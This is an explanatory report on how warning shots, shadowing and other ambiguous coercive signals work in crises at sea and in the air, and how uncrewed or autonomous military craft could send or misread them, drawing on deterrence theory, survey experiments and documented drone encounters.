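# How autonomous military systems could read warning shots, shadowing and other ambiguous signals in a crisis

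## What are coercive signals, and why are many left ambiguous?

A coercive signal is an act or message that a state uses to try to change another's behaviour by suggesting what may follow, without yet doing it. In a crisis at sea or in the air, a state might follow a rival's ship for days, fly close to its aircraft, or fire a shot aimed to miss. Armed forces developed these practices for human crews to interpret. Some craft now have nobody aboard, and some use software to choose part of their behaviour, which raises the question of how such a system could tell a warning from an attack or an accident. The real encounters described in this section all involved crewed ships and aircraft, because the theory and most of the record come from them.

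### The basic terms

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of coercion in the 1960s, starting from the difference between coercion and brute force. A state using brute force takes what it wants, and only the enemy's strength matters. Coercion exploits the enemy's "wants and fears", as Schelling put it in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Biddle (2020) explains in *Coercion Theory* that coercion therefore requires the target to make a decision, so even a much weaker target has some control over the outcome.

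Coercion takes two forms, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an act, and Biddle's everyday example is a sign advertising a burglar alarm. Compellence is a threat meant to bring about an act or end one already under way. In 1956, for example, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their military operations against Egypt. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time.

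In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling uses two cars to show why making someone act (compellence) is harder than deterring them. A driver who parks across a road deters an oncoming driver, who must then decide whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram a parked car to make it move must build up so much speed that he cannot stop, yet still leave the other driver time to get clear. Compellence therefore needs a visible first move and a deadline. It also needs an assurance, because "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a choice only if the listener believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Many signals at sea are compellent, since they try to end something the other side is already doing, such as an overflight or a patrol.

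Whether the target gives way depends heavily on its view of the sender's resolve, or willingness to fight over the dispute. No one can observe resolve directly. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's main problem was to judge how far the Soviet Union would go. He could not determine that by counting the missiles on the island.

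Misjudgment can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which someone acts deliberately but does not expect the act to make the conflict more violent. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND monograph on escalation, describes a case from NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia. Planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target only because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. The monograph explains that thresholds exist in the minds of the participants, so one side can cross a line that it does not know is there. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, defines the term in nearly the same way, as crossing a threshold that the actor thinks is benign but the opponent thinks is significant. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act, as when a software fault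 fires a gun. If a commander ordered a routine patrol pattern and a rival took it for a blockade, the resulting escalation would be inadvertent.

### The steps of an encounter

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder. The best-known version, by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, had 44 rungs and ran up to all-out nuclear war. An encounter between two ships occupies only the lowest rungs, but as Johnson cautions about Kahn's ladder, the parties can still skip rungs, climb back down, or be on different rungs without knowing it.

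| Step | What the sender usually means | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio hail | Identify yourself, or keep away | An ordinary safety call; an attempt to put a legal claim on record |
| Shadowing | We are watching and could act | Intelligence gathering; taking up position for an attack |
| Close approach | Leave, or accept the risk of collision | Poor handling; a look at the other craft's equipment; a commander acting without orders |
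| Pointing a fire-control radar | We could fire within moments | A drill; an operator's mistake; actual preparation to fire |
| Flare | Pay attention and turn away | A distress call; illumination; a decoy against missiles |
| Warning shot | Stop or turn, or the next shot may hit | An attempt to prevent a collision; gunnery practice; an aimed shot that missed |
| Disabling fire | You will stop whether you agree or not | The opening of an attack meant to sink the ship |

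A fire-control radar supplies a weapon with the target's position. If the target is a warship or combat aircraft, its crew can often detect the beam. They then know that a weapon may be ready, but not whether anyone has decided to use it. Disabling fire, usually aimed at engines or steering, is a borderline case of coercion because it begins to take away the target's choice.

Even the mild steps can carry a threat. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Estonia's attempt to detain the *Jaguar*, a tanker in Russia's "shadow fleet", which carries Russian oil around sanctions. Russia scrambled a Su-35S fighter, which violated NATO airspace, and the Estonians withdrew. Russian warships and submarines have since begun escorting such tankers through the Baltic, the English Channel and the North Atlantic. They do not escort every tanker, and a navy considering boarding one has to guess whether Russia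 would fight for it.

During a close approach, the crew of the target aircraft must wonder about the other pilot's skill as well as their intentions (RANE, *Why Russia Harasses U.S. Aircraft*, 2016). In July 2014 a Russian jet so alarmed the crew of an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft over the Baltic that they fled into Swedish airspace without meaning to. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot. Earlier collisions, mostly between ships, had led to the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea (INCSEA), and Pacific navies later added a non-binding code for unplanned encounters (CUES).

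On 16 June 2026 the Russian frigate *Admiral Grigorovich* fired warning shots near a British yacht in fog, according to Reuters' *Russian frigate fires warning shots near UK waters to avert yacht collision* (2026). The frigate's crew had first tried to make contact. Xinhua's *Russian frigate fires warning shots against British yacht to prevent collision* (2026) reports that they sounded an audible warning, then used small arms once the distance had closed to 150 metres, and that the yacht turned away. Two days earlier British commandos had boarded a suspected shadow-fleet ship in the same part of the Channel, so the shots could easily have been mistaken for a response to the boarding.

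Britain's defence ministry called the incident isolated and accepted that the Russians had been trying to prevent a collision, according to the AFP report *Russian warship fires 'warning shots' at UK yacht in Channel*, in Space War. A British defence source added that the frigate seemed to be drifting, which might have made its crew feel more vulnerable. The source was inferring the crew's state of mind, since the range, sound and fall of the shots would have been the same if the captain had been angry about the tanker.

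### Signals, indices and tacit bargaining

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided such evidence into signals and indices, a distinction Snyder summarises in *Robert Jervis*. Signals are statements or acts chosen to convey an actor's intentions, and a liar can produce them as easily as an honest actor. Indices are features of behaviour that observers trust because they seem too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. A radio message saying that a patrol is routine is a signal. A unilateral cut in a state's armed forces is closer to an index because, on the theory Yarhi-Milo describes, it reduces the state's ability to fight and so reveals something about whether it intends to. Scholars now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals". Costly signals are acts whose drawbacks would deter a state unwilling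 to fight from imitating them.

An actor that learns which indices its opponent trusts can try to stage them, so the boundary between signals and indices can shift. Jervis examined this manipulation too. His later work on perception argues that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see and overestimate how far an opponent intended the harm it caused. These biases make human crews a flawed standard for judging a machine.

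Rivals can still coordinate without talking. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, calls this tacit bargaining, in which communication is incomplete or impossible. Two people who lose each other in a department store can often meet again because each looks for a focal point, a place so obvious that the other will think it obvious too. Schelling tried such problems on informal samples of respondents. In one, each commanded an army and had to draw the line his troops would occupy, knowing that overlapping lines meant a fight. Most respondents on both sides drew the line exactly along a river, while the 15 who avoided the river drew 14 different lines.

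People who reach an agreement without speaking tend to settle on an option that differs in kind from the alternatives. Schelling's wartime example is "no gas", which held through the Second World War largely as a tacit agreement. "Some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. The same reasoning helps to explain why the encounter steps work as well as they do. Firing differs in kind from not firing, and a miss differs in kind from a hit. Distance is what a sensor measures best, but a pass at 150 metres differs from one at 200 only in degree.

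However, focal points depend on shared background. Schelling lists among their sources "who the parties are and what they know about each other." He remarks that ordinary people lost in a circular area might go to its centre, but only a mathematician would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Extra information can also disrupt coordination. In a problem about dividing a tax, respondents who saw only the two incomes mostly split the tax in proportion to income. When Schelling added family size and spending habits, most fell back on equal shares. A program that weighs hundreds of variables may find a pattern no human opponent would notice, so the two sides could not use it to coordinate.

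In another variant, one parachutist knew where his partner had landed, but the partner knew nothing. Most of the ignorant partners sat still, and nearly all the informed players walked the whole way to them. Being unable to receive a message helped the ignorant partners, but only because the informed players knew about this inability. A captain facing an unfamiliar uncrewed vessel, by contrast, may not know which messages it can receive.

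### Why senders leave the meaning open

Some vagueness is unavoidable because no government can define in advance every trespass it would fight over. Schelling notes that a government is unlikely to start a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across a border. It can also be unclear whether a government ordered an act at all. In a talk summarised by NSI, the RAND researcher Andrew Stravers warned that some incidents in a dataset of Russian behaviour, such as a destroyer's dangerous pass near a disabled American cruiser, might be the work of officers acting without orders.

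States often make signals ambiguous on purpose, most commonly so that they can back down. A state can test another's commitment by crossing a line slightly, then pretend the crossing was a mistake if it meets resistance. If nobody objects, it carries on and has a precedent. Schelling compares this to someone whose car nudges the fender of the car in his way, rather than charging it, and who blames an impetuous chauffeur if the other driver refuses to move. The excuse also helps the target, which can let the matter pass without seeming to have yielded to a threat.

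A sender may also leave a signal ambiguous to make an opponent anxious, or avoid agreeing on limits so that the opponent fears a wider war. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on the island of Quemoy, depending on whether the attack looked like a prelude to one on Formosa, now Taiwan. Schelling saw some use in a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, since it makes opponents less tempted to exploit loopholes.

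Governments also leave signals ambiguous because they are addressing several audiences at once. When Kennedy announced the naval quarantine of Cuba, the Soviet government circulated a statement at the United Nations accusing the United States of piracy. Schelling points out that the Soviets avoided saying that the American action required a firm response from them. The statement could therefore convey outrage to onlookers and restraint to Washington, whereas a plainer one would have conveyed only one of the two.

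Ambiguity weakens compellence most, because a target that does not know what will satisfy the sender cannot comply, however frightened it is. It is therefore more sensible to leave the consequence vague ("the next shot may hit") and make the demand plain ("turn away"). States do not always manage this. RAND's *Understanding Russian Coercive Signaling* (Charap, Stravers, Drennan and colleagues, 2022) found that assertive Russian maritime incidents in the Black or Baltic Seas were seven times as frequent in months when an American ship with the Aegis air-defence system was present. That is good evidence that the incidents were responses to something, but it took a statistical study to establish this, and the American crew would not have had one available at the time. Precautions can also be misread. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) notes that evacuating civilians from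 a tense area can look like a step toward war.

### Crews, remote pilots and software

Some uncrewed craft still rely on a person to interpret signals. A remotely piloted craft is controlled by a person over a communications link, who can recognise a flare if a camera points the right way and the link holds. An autonomous system, once started, selects some of its own actions. It may only steer around traffic, leaving every decision about weapons to people ashore, or it may apply rules to determine when to fire without a human decision. A remotely piloted craft can also become autonomous during an encounter, for instance when jamming cuts its link.

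When a crew faces an autonomous craft, each has difficulty interpreting the other's signals. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a hypothetical naval blockade of armed autonomous craft that will engage any foreign vessel within a set distance. The captains of approaching crewed ships must judge whether the craft will really engage, with no opposing captain to hail or size up. The craft's code tests only distance, so they would respond to a probe, such as the kind of deniable nudge Schelling described, just as they would to an attack.

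When the craft on both sides are autonomous, nobody on the scene can recognise a bluff or excuse a clumsy turn, and each program responds to the other's reactions. Remote human supervisors for both craft restore some judgment, but they see the encounter through sensors and software labels. A label such as "hostile manoeuvre" may reach the screen without the doubt a lookout would have voiced, and the supervisors may have too little time to ask about it.

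In Sacks's account, a signal succeeds only if the other side receives it and interprets it as the sender intended. Just Security argues that software is weak at interpretation because programs find patterns in data that their designers judged representative of the past, and those patterns may be irrelevant to the current crisis. The argument is based on how such systems work, without supporting measurements, but the Channel incident illustrates it. The people on the yacht heard gunfire and turned away, presumably taking it for granted that the firing would stop once they did, though no one had told them so. An autonomous vessel in the same place would act on that unspoken assurance only if its designers had provided for it or if it had somehow learned to do so in training.

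## What makes a threat believable when no one is aboard or a machine decides?

The people on the yacht in the Channel readily believed that a warship might fire again, but in most crises the target needs persuading, because even a government that would never fight has good reason to sound as if it would. Words alone won't persuade the target, so governments turn to costly signals.

Many traditional signals of resolve put people in danger. A government might send sailors within range of the other side's guns, or station soldiers where an invader would have to kill them. A government that sends an uncrewed boat risks only the boat. If it also lets the boat's software decide when to fire, it gives up some of its freedom to back down, which may worry a rival more than a crew would. Removing the crew can therefore make a threat less believable, while letting software make the decision can make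 it more believable.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can back up a threat. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer if they fail to carry out the threat. In this literature, the penalty is usually an audience cost, the political damage a domestic public inflicts on a leader who backs down.

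Suppose that a state holds a reef and a rival is thinking of seizing it. The reef is worth 10 to the defender if it is resolved and only 3 if it is not, and the rival cannot see which. The defender would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost it 3. In the notation of Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, who build on Fearon's model, fighting is worth pω − c, where p is the chance of winning, ω the value of the prize and c the cost of war:

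- resolved defender: 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4
- unresolved defender: 0.7 × 3 − 3 = −0.9

Giving up the reef without a fight is worth 0 to either defender, so the resolved one would fight for it and the unresolved one would not. We assume for now that the rival stays away if it is sure the defender will fight and attacks if it is sure the defender won't.

The defender could try to prove its resolve by spending some amount, s, on a show of force. A resolved defender that convinces the rival keeps the reef and ends up with 10 − s. If it does nothing, the rival attacks and the defender fights for a result worth 4, so it will spend up to 6 to avoid that. An unresolved defender gets 3 − s from a successful bluff and 0 from giving up, so it will bluff whenever the display costs less than 3. Only a display costing between 3 and 6 therefore distinguishes a resolved defender from an unresolved one. An uncrewed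 patrol costing 1 would not convince the rival, because the rival can work out that an unresolved defender would gain 2 from a successful bluff with the same patrol.

A crewed patrol might cost a government 4, counting the danger to its sailors, and that would be enough to make its threat believable. Four uncrewed patrols, or one kept on station four times as long, would also be enough. A threat can be believable with or without a crew, as long as a government that didn't intend to carry it out would refuse the cost.

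Suppose the defender's leader has publicly promised never to give up the reef and would suffer a political penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty is above 0.9, even the unresolved defender will fight, since a war worth −0.9 is better than a retreat worth, say, −1. The rival sees that it would face a war either way and stays away, so the leader never incurs the penalty. A penalty of 1 that applies only on retreat thus achieves what a patrol costing 1 could not. Fearon accordingly found that tying hands leaves leaders better off on average than sinking costs.

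Tying hands has a drawback when some rivals will attack whatever the defender does. An unresolved defender that ties its hands gets a payoff of 3 if the rival backs off and −0.9 if it does not, so the gamble is worth taking if at least about 23 percent of rivals back off. If 25 percent do, the defender would end up fighting three times out of four, in a war it considers worse than surrender. An unresolved defender relying on sunk costs would have handed over the reef peacefully.

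Leaders may not be able to create a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. Sawada and colleagues review the research and find reasonable evidence that such penalties, known as audience costs, exist, but weaker evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader. When the penalty is too small, unresolved leaders make promises and then break them. Rivals therefore have reason to test such promises, and some will test a defender who intends to keep them.

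Real deployments usually both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army sinks costs and also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Leaders can then bluff in equilibrium, which they never do in Fearon's two pure cases. An armed patrol boat likewise sinks costs by burning fuel every day and ties hands by already being in the right place if shooting starts.

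### Do uncrewed craft risk too little?

The reef example suggests that uncrewed craft make poor signals. *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart, 2014) traces the long tradition behind this conclusion to Schelling's image of an army that burns the bridge behind it, and to the American troops stationed in Germany during the Cold War. Those troops were there to draw the United States into a war if a Soviet invasion killed them, not to win a ground war themselves. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. A squadron of uncrewed boats makes a poor tripwire because sinking it kills nobody.

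Zegart rejects part of this tradition. On Zegart's view, a costly signal shows that a government is willing to start using force but is weak evidence that it will continue, because voters tire of casualties and the adversary knows this. Drones put few lives at risk and need little money or political support, so a government can credibly threaten to keep using them indefinitely. Zegart put the price of an MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted strike aircraft, at about $12 million, roughly a tenth that of a crewed F-22. Keeping one American service member in Afghanistan for the 2014 financial year cost an estimated $2.1 million.

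Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers attending the U.S. National Defense University and Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford's account of the work, the findings challenge the belief that costly threats are the most credible. Zegart argued that as wars grow longer, resolve becomes "more about sustaining than initiating action". The officers' experience makes their opinions better evidence than those of students, but they were judging a hypothetical confrontation involving next-generation combat drones that were still in development. Zegart also limited the claim to states with armed drones confronting states without them.

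Zegart's argument concerns the cost of war more than the cost of the signal. In the reef example, if uncrewed craft cut the defender's cost of fighting from 3 to 1, war becomes worth 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 to the previously unresolved defender. That defender would now fight for the reef, as it would at any cost below 2.1. A cheap patrol no longer needs to show which type of defender sent it, because both would fight.

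Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, distinguish threats between equal rivals from threats between unequal ones. Against a much weaker state, a strong one can confine the fighting to machines and suffer little. They cite 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 in which no pilot died. The target knows how easily the strong state could act, so it takes even a cheap mobilisation seriously. Against a state that can strike back at cities and bases, using machines hardly reduces the harm of war, because most of that harm comes from what the enemy does. Sending low-cost machines to confront a nuclear power would show almost nothing about a government's willingness to endure a nuclear war. Sterbenz and Trager expect such rivals to keep using tripwire forces, and expect the willingness to risk lives to become a stronger signal as it becomes less common.

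When using force carries little risk, a strong state may also start threatening weaker rivals over minor issues that it would previously have left alone. Its private demands may become less convincing, because making them risks little and so reveals little about its resolve. Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states to rely more on their reputation for following through, which gives both sides another reason to fight when a threat is challenged.

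They write about autonomous weapons, but most of the savings they describe come from having nobody aboard, and their figures come from remotely piloted aircraft. An uncrewed boat steered from shore would change the calculation in much the same way as one that steered itself. Their paper is also theoretical. They suggest that American drone operations in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Yemen may reflect the lower cost of getting involved, but they don't test this.

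Between two capable navies, whether an uncrewed vessel makes a threat believable depends on what is being threatened. The vessel can shadow a warship for weeks, so its owner can credibly threaten to keep it there, but its presence is weak evidence that the owner would go to war if the warship refused to leave. Its persistence may also weaken the threat, because forcing a ship to leave requires a believable promise to stop once it does. Grieco and Hutto studied counterterrorism and concluded that armed drones inflict heavy harm but complicate threats and "assurances of restraint", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). Terrorist groups differ from navies in many ways, but a captain who has had a drone overhead for a month might reasonably doubt that turning away would get rid of it.

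### Handing the decision to a machine

If an uncrewed craft risks too little to make a threat convincing, its owner might instead limit its own ability to back down by letting software decide when to fire. Schelling proposed a similar idea during the Cold War, when he asked how a government could use nuclear threats that would be suicidal to carry out because the opponent could retaliate. His answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". The government acts in ways that raise the risk of war through accident, confusion or loss of control, rather than promising to start one, and leaves the opponent to decide whether to put up with the danger.

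A government that would never choose war can still gain by creating a risk of war that both sides share. Suppose the unresolved defender of the reef creates a one-in-ten chance of a war worth −0.9 to it, and the rival gives way the rest of the time. The defender averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.61, compared with 0 if it gives up the reef. But the rival may decide that a one-in-ten risk is tolerable and stay where it is.

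Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation can go further than most ways of raising nuclear risk, such as putting missiles on high alert, which still leave a person to decide whether to launch. A computer does not weigh the consequences unless someone has programmed it to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that a computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." Schwartz and Horowitz compare activating an automated launch system to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

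The nearest historical example of a fully automated threat is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which was meant to guarantee retaliation after a first strike. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

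Because there is no historical case of a state using a fully automated launch system for coercion, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, people decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect such an attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and the automated version adds that the system is switched on.

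| Sample | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9% without automation | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
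| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first survey, respondents read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second survey because a real system might include an override, and they removed the matching sentence about Putin from the other version. The effect on belief remained. The change in willingness to cross the line was in the same direction but could now have been due to chance. The MPs read the revised wording. Because there were few of them, each read both versions of it in random order, which makes small differences easier to detect but also makes the contrast more obvious to the respondent.

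The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. The MPs found the automated threat no more believable, yet they were more inclined to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their 39 percent estimate when a machine was in charge, and reluctant to risk a nuclear war they could not talk their way out of. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for retreat. The second explanation recalls Schelling's impetuous chauffeur, except that here the target does the blaming. The surveys do not show which explanation is right. Either would mean that automation can make a target back down without convincing it that the threat is more likely to be carried out.

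Even in the first survey, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents supported defying Russia, depending on the version. In a later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the shifts "meaningful but modest" and note that large shares of both groups did not change their views. They also stress that the advantage they found does not justify building such a system, because it could malfunction or be hacked.

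### From nuclear launch to patrol craft

Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional coercion to future research, and several features of their scenario make it hard to apply to a boat armed with a machine gun.

Automation solves the problem that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. A state takes a much smaller risk when it fires across an intruder's bows, or even into its engines. Captains already believe that crewed warships will fire such shots, so automation has less credibility to add. The MPs' caution may not carry over to these encounters either. If they backed down because they could not exclude catastrophe, they would have less to fear from a threat to disable one boat, unless they expected the incident to lead to a larger war.

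The Russian threat in the scenario also had a stated trigger, so respondents knew which act would set off the launch and could avoid it. A captain who meets an autonomous patrol craft at sea may not know what its trigger is. Tying one's hands deters only those who know about it, and an intruder who crosses an unannounced line starts a fight that neither government intended. In *Dr. Strangelove*, which both Schwartz and Horowitz papers quote, the Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter because the Soviets had not yet announced it.

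Patrol boats also differ from automated nuclear systems in that a rival can test them by crossing a red line a little. If several boats fire at the same distance on several occasions, the rival may come to believe that they always will, which would give the defender a credible threat. But the rival would also learn how close it can safely come, and a state that likes to probe limits can use that knowledge.

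Delegation at sea is often partial. A government may let its boats operate autonomously but keep a communications link to recall them, and a rival who knows about the link will suspect that the government could still back down. Removing the link would commit the government more firmly but leave it unable to correct a mistake. Players in wargames have switched systems between human control and autonomy to send a message. Such a message works only if the other side notices the switch, which may not change how a boat looks or moves.

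For patrol craft, the surveys therefore suggest only that people may become somewhat more cautious when they are certain a machine will act and know what will make it act. But the respondents were citizens and legislators with time to think, and the captain of a ship approaching an unknown vessel lacks the information and time they had.

### Committing to the signal instead of the fight

Tying hands is dangerous because it can force a state that lacks resolve into a war. Sawada and colleagues propose that a state could instead commit to a rule about how it will signal, while remaining free to fight or back down. The state announces the rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. When a dispute arises, it learns its resolve and takes whatever action the rule prescribes. The rival, which knows the rule, sees the action and decides whether to attack. The state decides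 whether to fight only after the rival has chosen.

Ordinarily, a show of force has to be expensive enough that an unresolved state will not imitate it. If the rule has already assigned the unresolved state a different action, that state cannot imitate the show of force, so the expense is unnecessary and the two actions need only look different. In the reef example, the uncrewed patrol costing 1 was too cheap to convince anyone, but it would now be enough under a rule to send the patrol if resolved and otherwise do nothing.

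Sawada and colleagues then show that the state can often do better by reversing the rule. The state has to take the costly action either when it is resolved or when it is not, and it saves money by choosing whichever happens less often. If it expects to be resolved in most disputes, it should send the patrol only when it is not. The patrol would then mean that the state is not going to fight.

Suppose the reef's defender has an 80 percent chance of turning out to be resolved, and every rival would back off if it were sure of meeting resistance. The defender's average result under each arrangement is as follows.

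| Arrangement | Result if resolved | Result if unresolved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule; a resolved state spends 3 to prove itself | 7 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Rule: send the patrol if resolved | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Reversed rule: send the patrol if unresolved | 10 | −1 | 7.8 |
| Hands tied by a retreat penalty above 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 8.6 |

Sawada and colleagues prove that tying hands is still the best option whenever a state can create a large enough penalty for backing down. When it cannot, they find that a signalling rule is better for the defender than tying hands and leads to war less often. The rule saves the defender money compared with ordinary sunk costs, but the probability of war is the same because both reveal whether the defender is resolved. These results depend on some conditions. One concerns how widely rivals differ in the value they place on the prize, and the paper shows that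 this condition holds for several common distributions.

Governments already have arrangements that somewhat resemble such a rule. Sawada and colleagues mention DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness, which ties levels of threat to prepared and visible measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Russians would notice at once if American forces reduced their alert. He also wanted the bombers to stand down as soon as possible, because the alert was using up many spare parts.

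The paper's other suggestion is an automated system that assesses the state's resolve and takes the corresponding action, such as issuing warnings or expending ammunition without hurting anyone. An uncrewed patrol craft that fires warning shots comes close to this. Its software would control the signal but would not need authority to fire at anybody, and people would still decide whether to fight. Delegating this much is more attractive than building a doomsday machine, provided the rival understands what it is seeing.

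A reversed rule makes that condition hard to meet. Under it, a resolved state's boats would sit quietly while an unresolved state's boats sounded sirens and fired into the water. A captain who had not read the rule would think the quiet boats were harmless. Strangers have to rely on meanings they already share, as in Schelling's experiments, and few sailors see gunfire as a sign of weakness. A published code of signals could assign unusual meanings to some acts, but a crew would find it hard to trust the code over the sound of gunfire.

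### Can the rival know the rule?

The model assumes that the rival can see the rule. In practice, the rival would have to discover the rule, and believe both that it is in force and that nobody will interfere with it once a crisis begins.

The rule is easiest to discover if it is a law, because anyone can read a statute, although the military plans for carrying it out are usually secret. Software is harder to inspect. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that governments are very unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The owner of an armed patrol craft would have a similar worry, since a rival who knew exactly when it would fire could work out how to get past it. Even shared code might not help much if the system had learned its behaviour from data, because the code might not contain a short rule to read. A rival who had inspected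 one version also could not be sure that the boats at sea were running it.

A more basic difficulty is that the rule takes the state's resolve as its input, and only the state's leaders know how strong that resolve is. An algorithm could count the ships in an area or measure the distance to a reef, but someone would have to enter a figure for how much the cabinet cares about the reef. If a minister enters it, the minister can lie, and the machine will send the wrong signal. A law requiring officials to report the government's true resolve would face the same problem. The state has to commit to entering an accurate figure as well as to following the rule, and it is not obvious how a rival could verify that the figure is accurate.

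Under the rule that only a resolved state sends the patrol, an unresolved state gets 0 if it obeys and 3 − 1 = 2 if it sends the patrol anyway, so cheating gains it 2. Under the reversed rule, an unresolved state that obeys sends the patrol, gives up the reef and gets −1. If it cheats by leaving the boat in harbour, it keeps the reef and gets 3, a gain of 4. The reversed rule is less of a burden on an honest state, but it doubles the gain from cheating. It also makes cheating hard to detect, because the cheat only has to do nothing. Once a rival suspects this, leaving the boat in harbour no longer deters anyone, and the state must again prove its resolve with a signal that lowers its payoff by 3 or more.

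Sawada and colleagues leave to future research the cases in which the state can change its plan or intervene in the algorithm. They cite earlier experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz as evidence that people see automated systems as a commitment, but those experiments do little to show that a rival would believe such a system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and that the system was on, so their surveys measured what people do once they believe this.

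Schwartz and Horowitz consider how a state might convince a rival that its claim of automation is true. High stakes would help, as would a reputation for telling the truth about such systems, or a regime known to distrust its own officers. A leader could make the claim publicly, which would put the leader's reputation at risk if it proved false. The rival's spies might also find out. None of these offers certainty, and states have a reason to lie because automation can help them coerce rivals. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a reasonable chance that the claim is true may be enough to make a target consider backing down. That seems plausible when the possible result is nuclear war. A signalling rule for patrol boats needs more trust, because a signal that demands little of the sender works only if the rival accepts that the other kind of state could not have sent it.

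There is little direct evidence on how states behave when they do not know a rival's rules. The wargames in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* come closest. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, ran them in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' national security experience. All the players advised one nuclear-armed state in a dispute with another, whose moves the organisers had fixed in advance. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI, while the other lacked that information.

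In the opening crisis, the two groups applied about the same amount of pressure overall but distributed it differently. Players without the information made 60 percent of their choices at a middle level of escalation, to test the rival's capabilities and resolve, compared with 36 percent for players who had it. The uninformed players also made fewer of the mildest moves, four compared with ten. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, they chose a significantly more aggressive military response, which they defended as escalating to de-escalate. The two groups' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ.

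The figures are uncertain because there were only 29 players. The games also concerned AI used throughout a government's decision-making, under human leaders, and included no autonomous patrol craft. The players' reaction is still sensible for a captain facing a boat whose firing rule is secret. Sending something cheap towards the boat and watching its response would reveal the distance at which it opens fire, but not whether its government is prepared to fight over what happens next.

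## What happened when uncrewed craft were warned, harassed, seized or shot down?

States already send cheap uncrewed craft towards each other's forces and watch how they respond. Since 2016 rival forces have radioed such craft, jammed them, sprayed them with fuel, hauled them out of the water and shot them down. In most of these encounters a person was steering the craft remotely. The exceptions were an underwater glider and some sail-powered boats, which followed routes that people had set. No public account describes any of these craft using its own software to interpret a warning. These encounters are therefore good evidence of how people signal to each other around uncrewed craft, but only indirect evidence of how a machine would read a signal.

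Eight encounters outside open war are well enough documented to compare.

| Encounter | Signal and channel | Could the craft or its operator receive it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016: China takes a US underwater glider | The seizure itself; radio talk between two crewed ships | The glider could not; the crew of its parent ship watched | China returned it after five days |
| June 2019: Iran shoots down a US RQ-4 | Radio warnings, according to Iran; then a missile | Disputed | The US prepared a strike and cancelled it |
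| July 2019: USS Boxer jams a drone | Radio calls, according to the US; then jamming | Unknown | Iran denied losing a drone |
| August–September 2022: Iran seizes three US Saildrones | The seizures; radio warnings to a US warship, according to Iran | The crews of nearby US warships could | Iran let them go within a day |
| August–September 2022: Taiwan fires at drones over Kinmen | Flares, warning shots, then aimed fire | Yes, if the operator was watching the camera | One drone left; troops shot down another |
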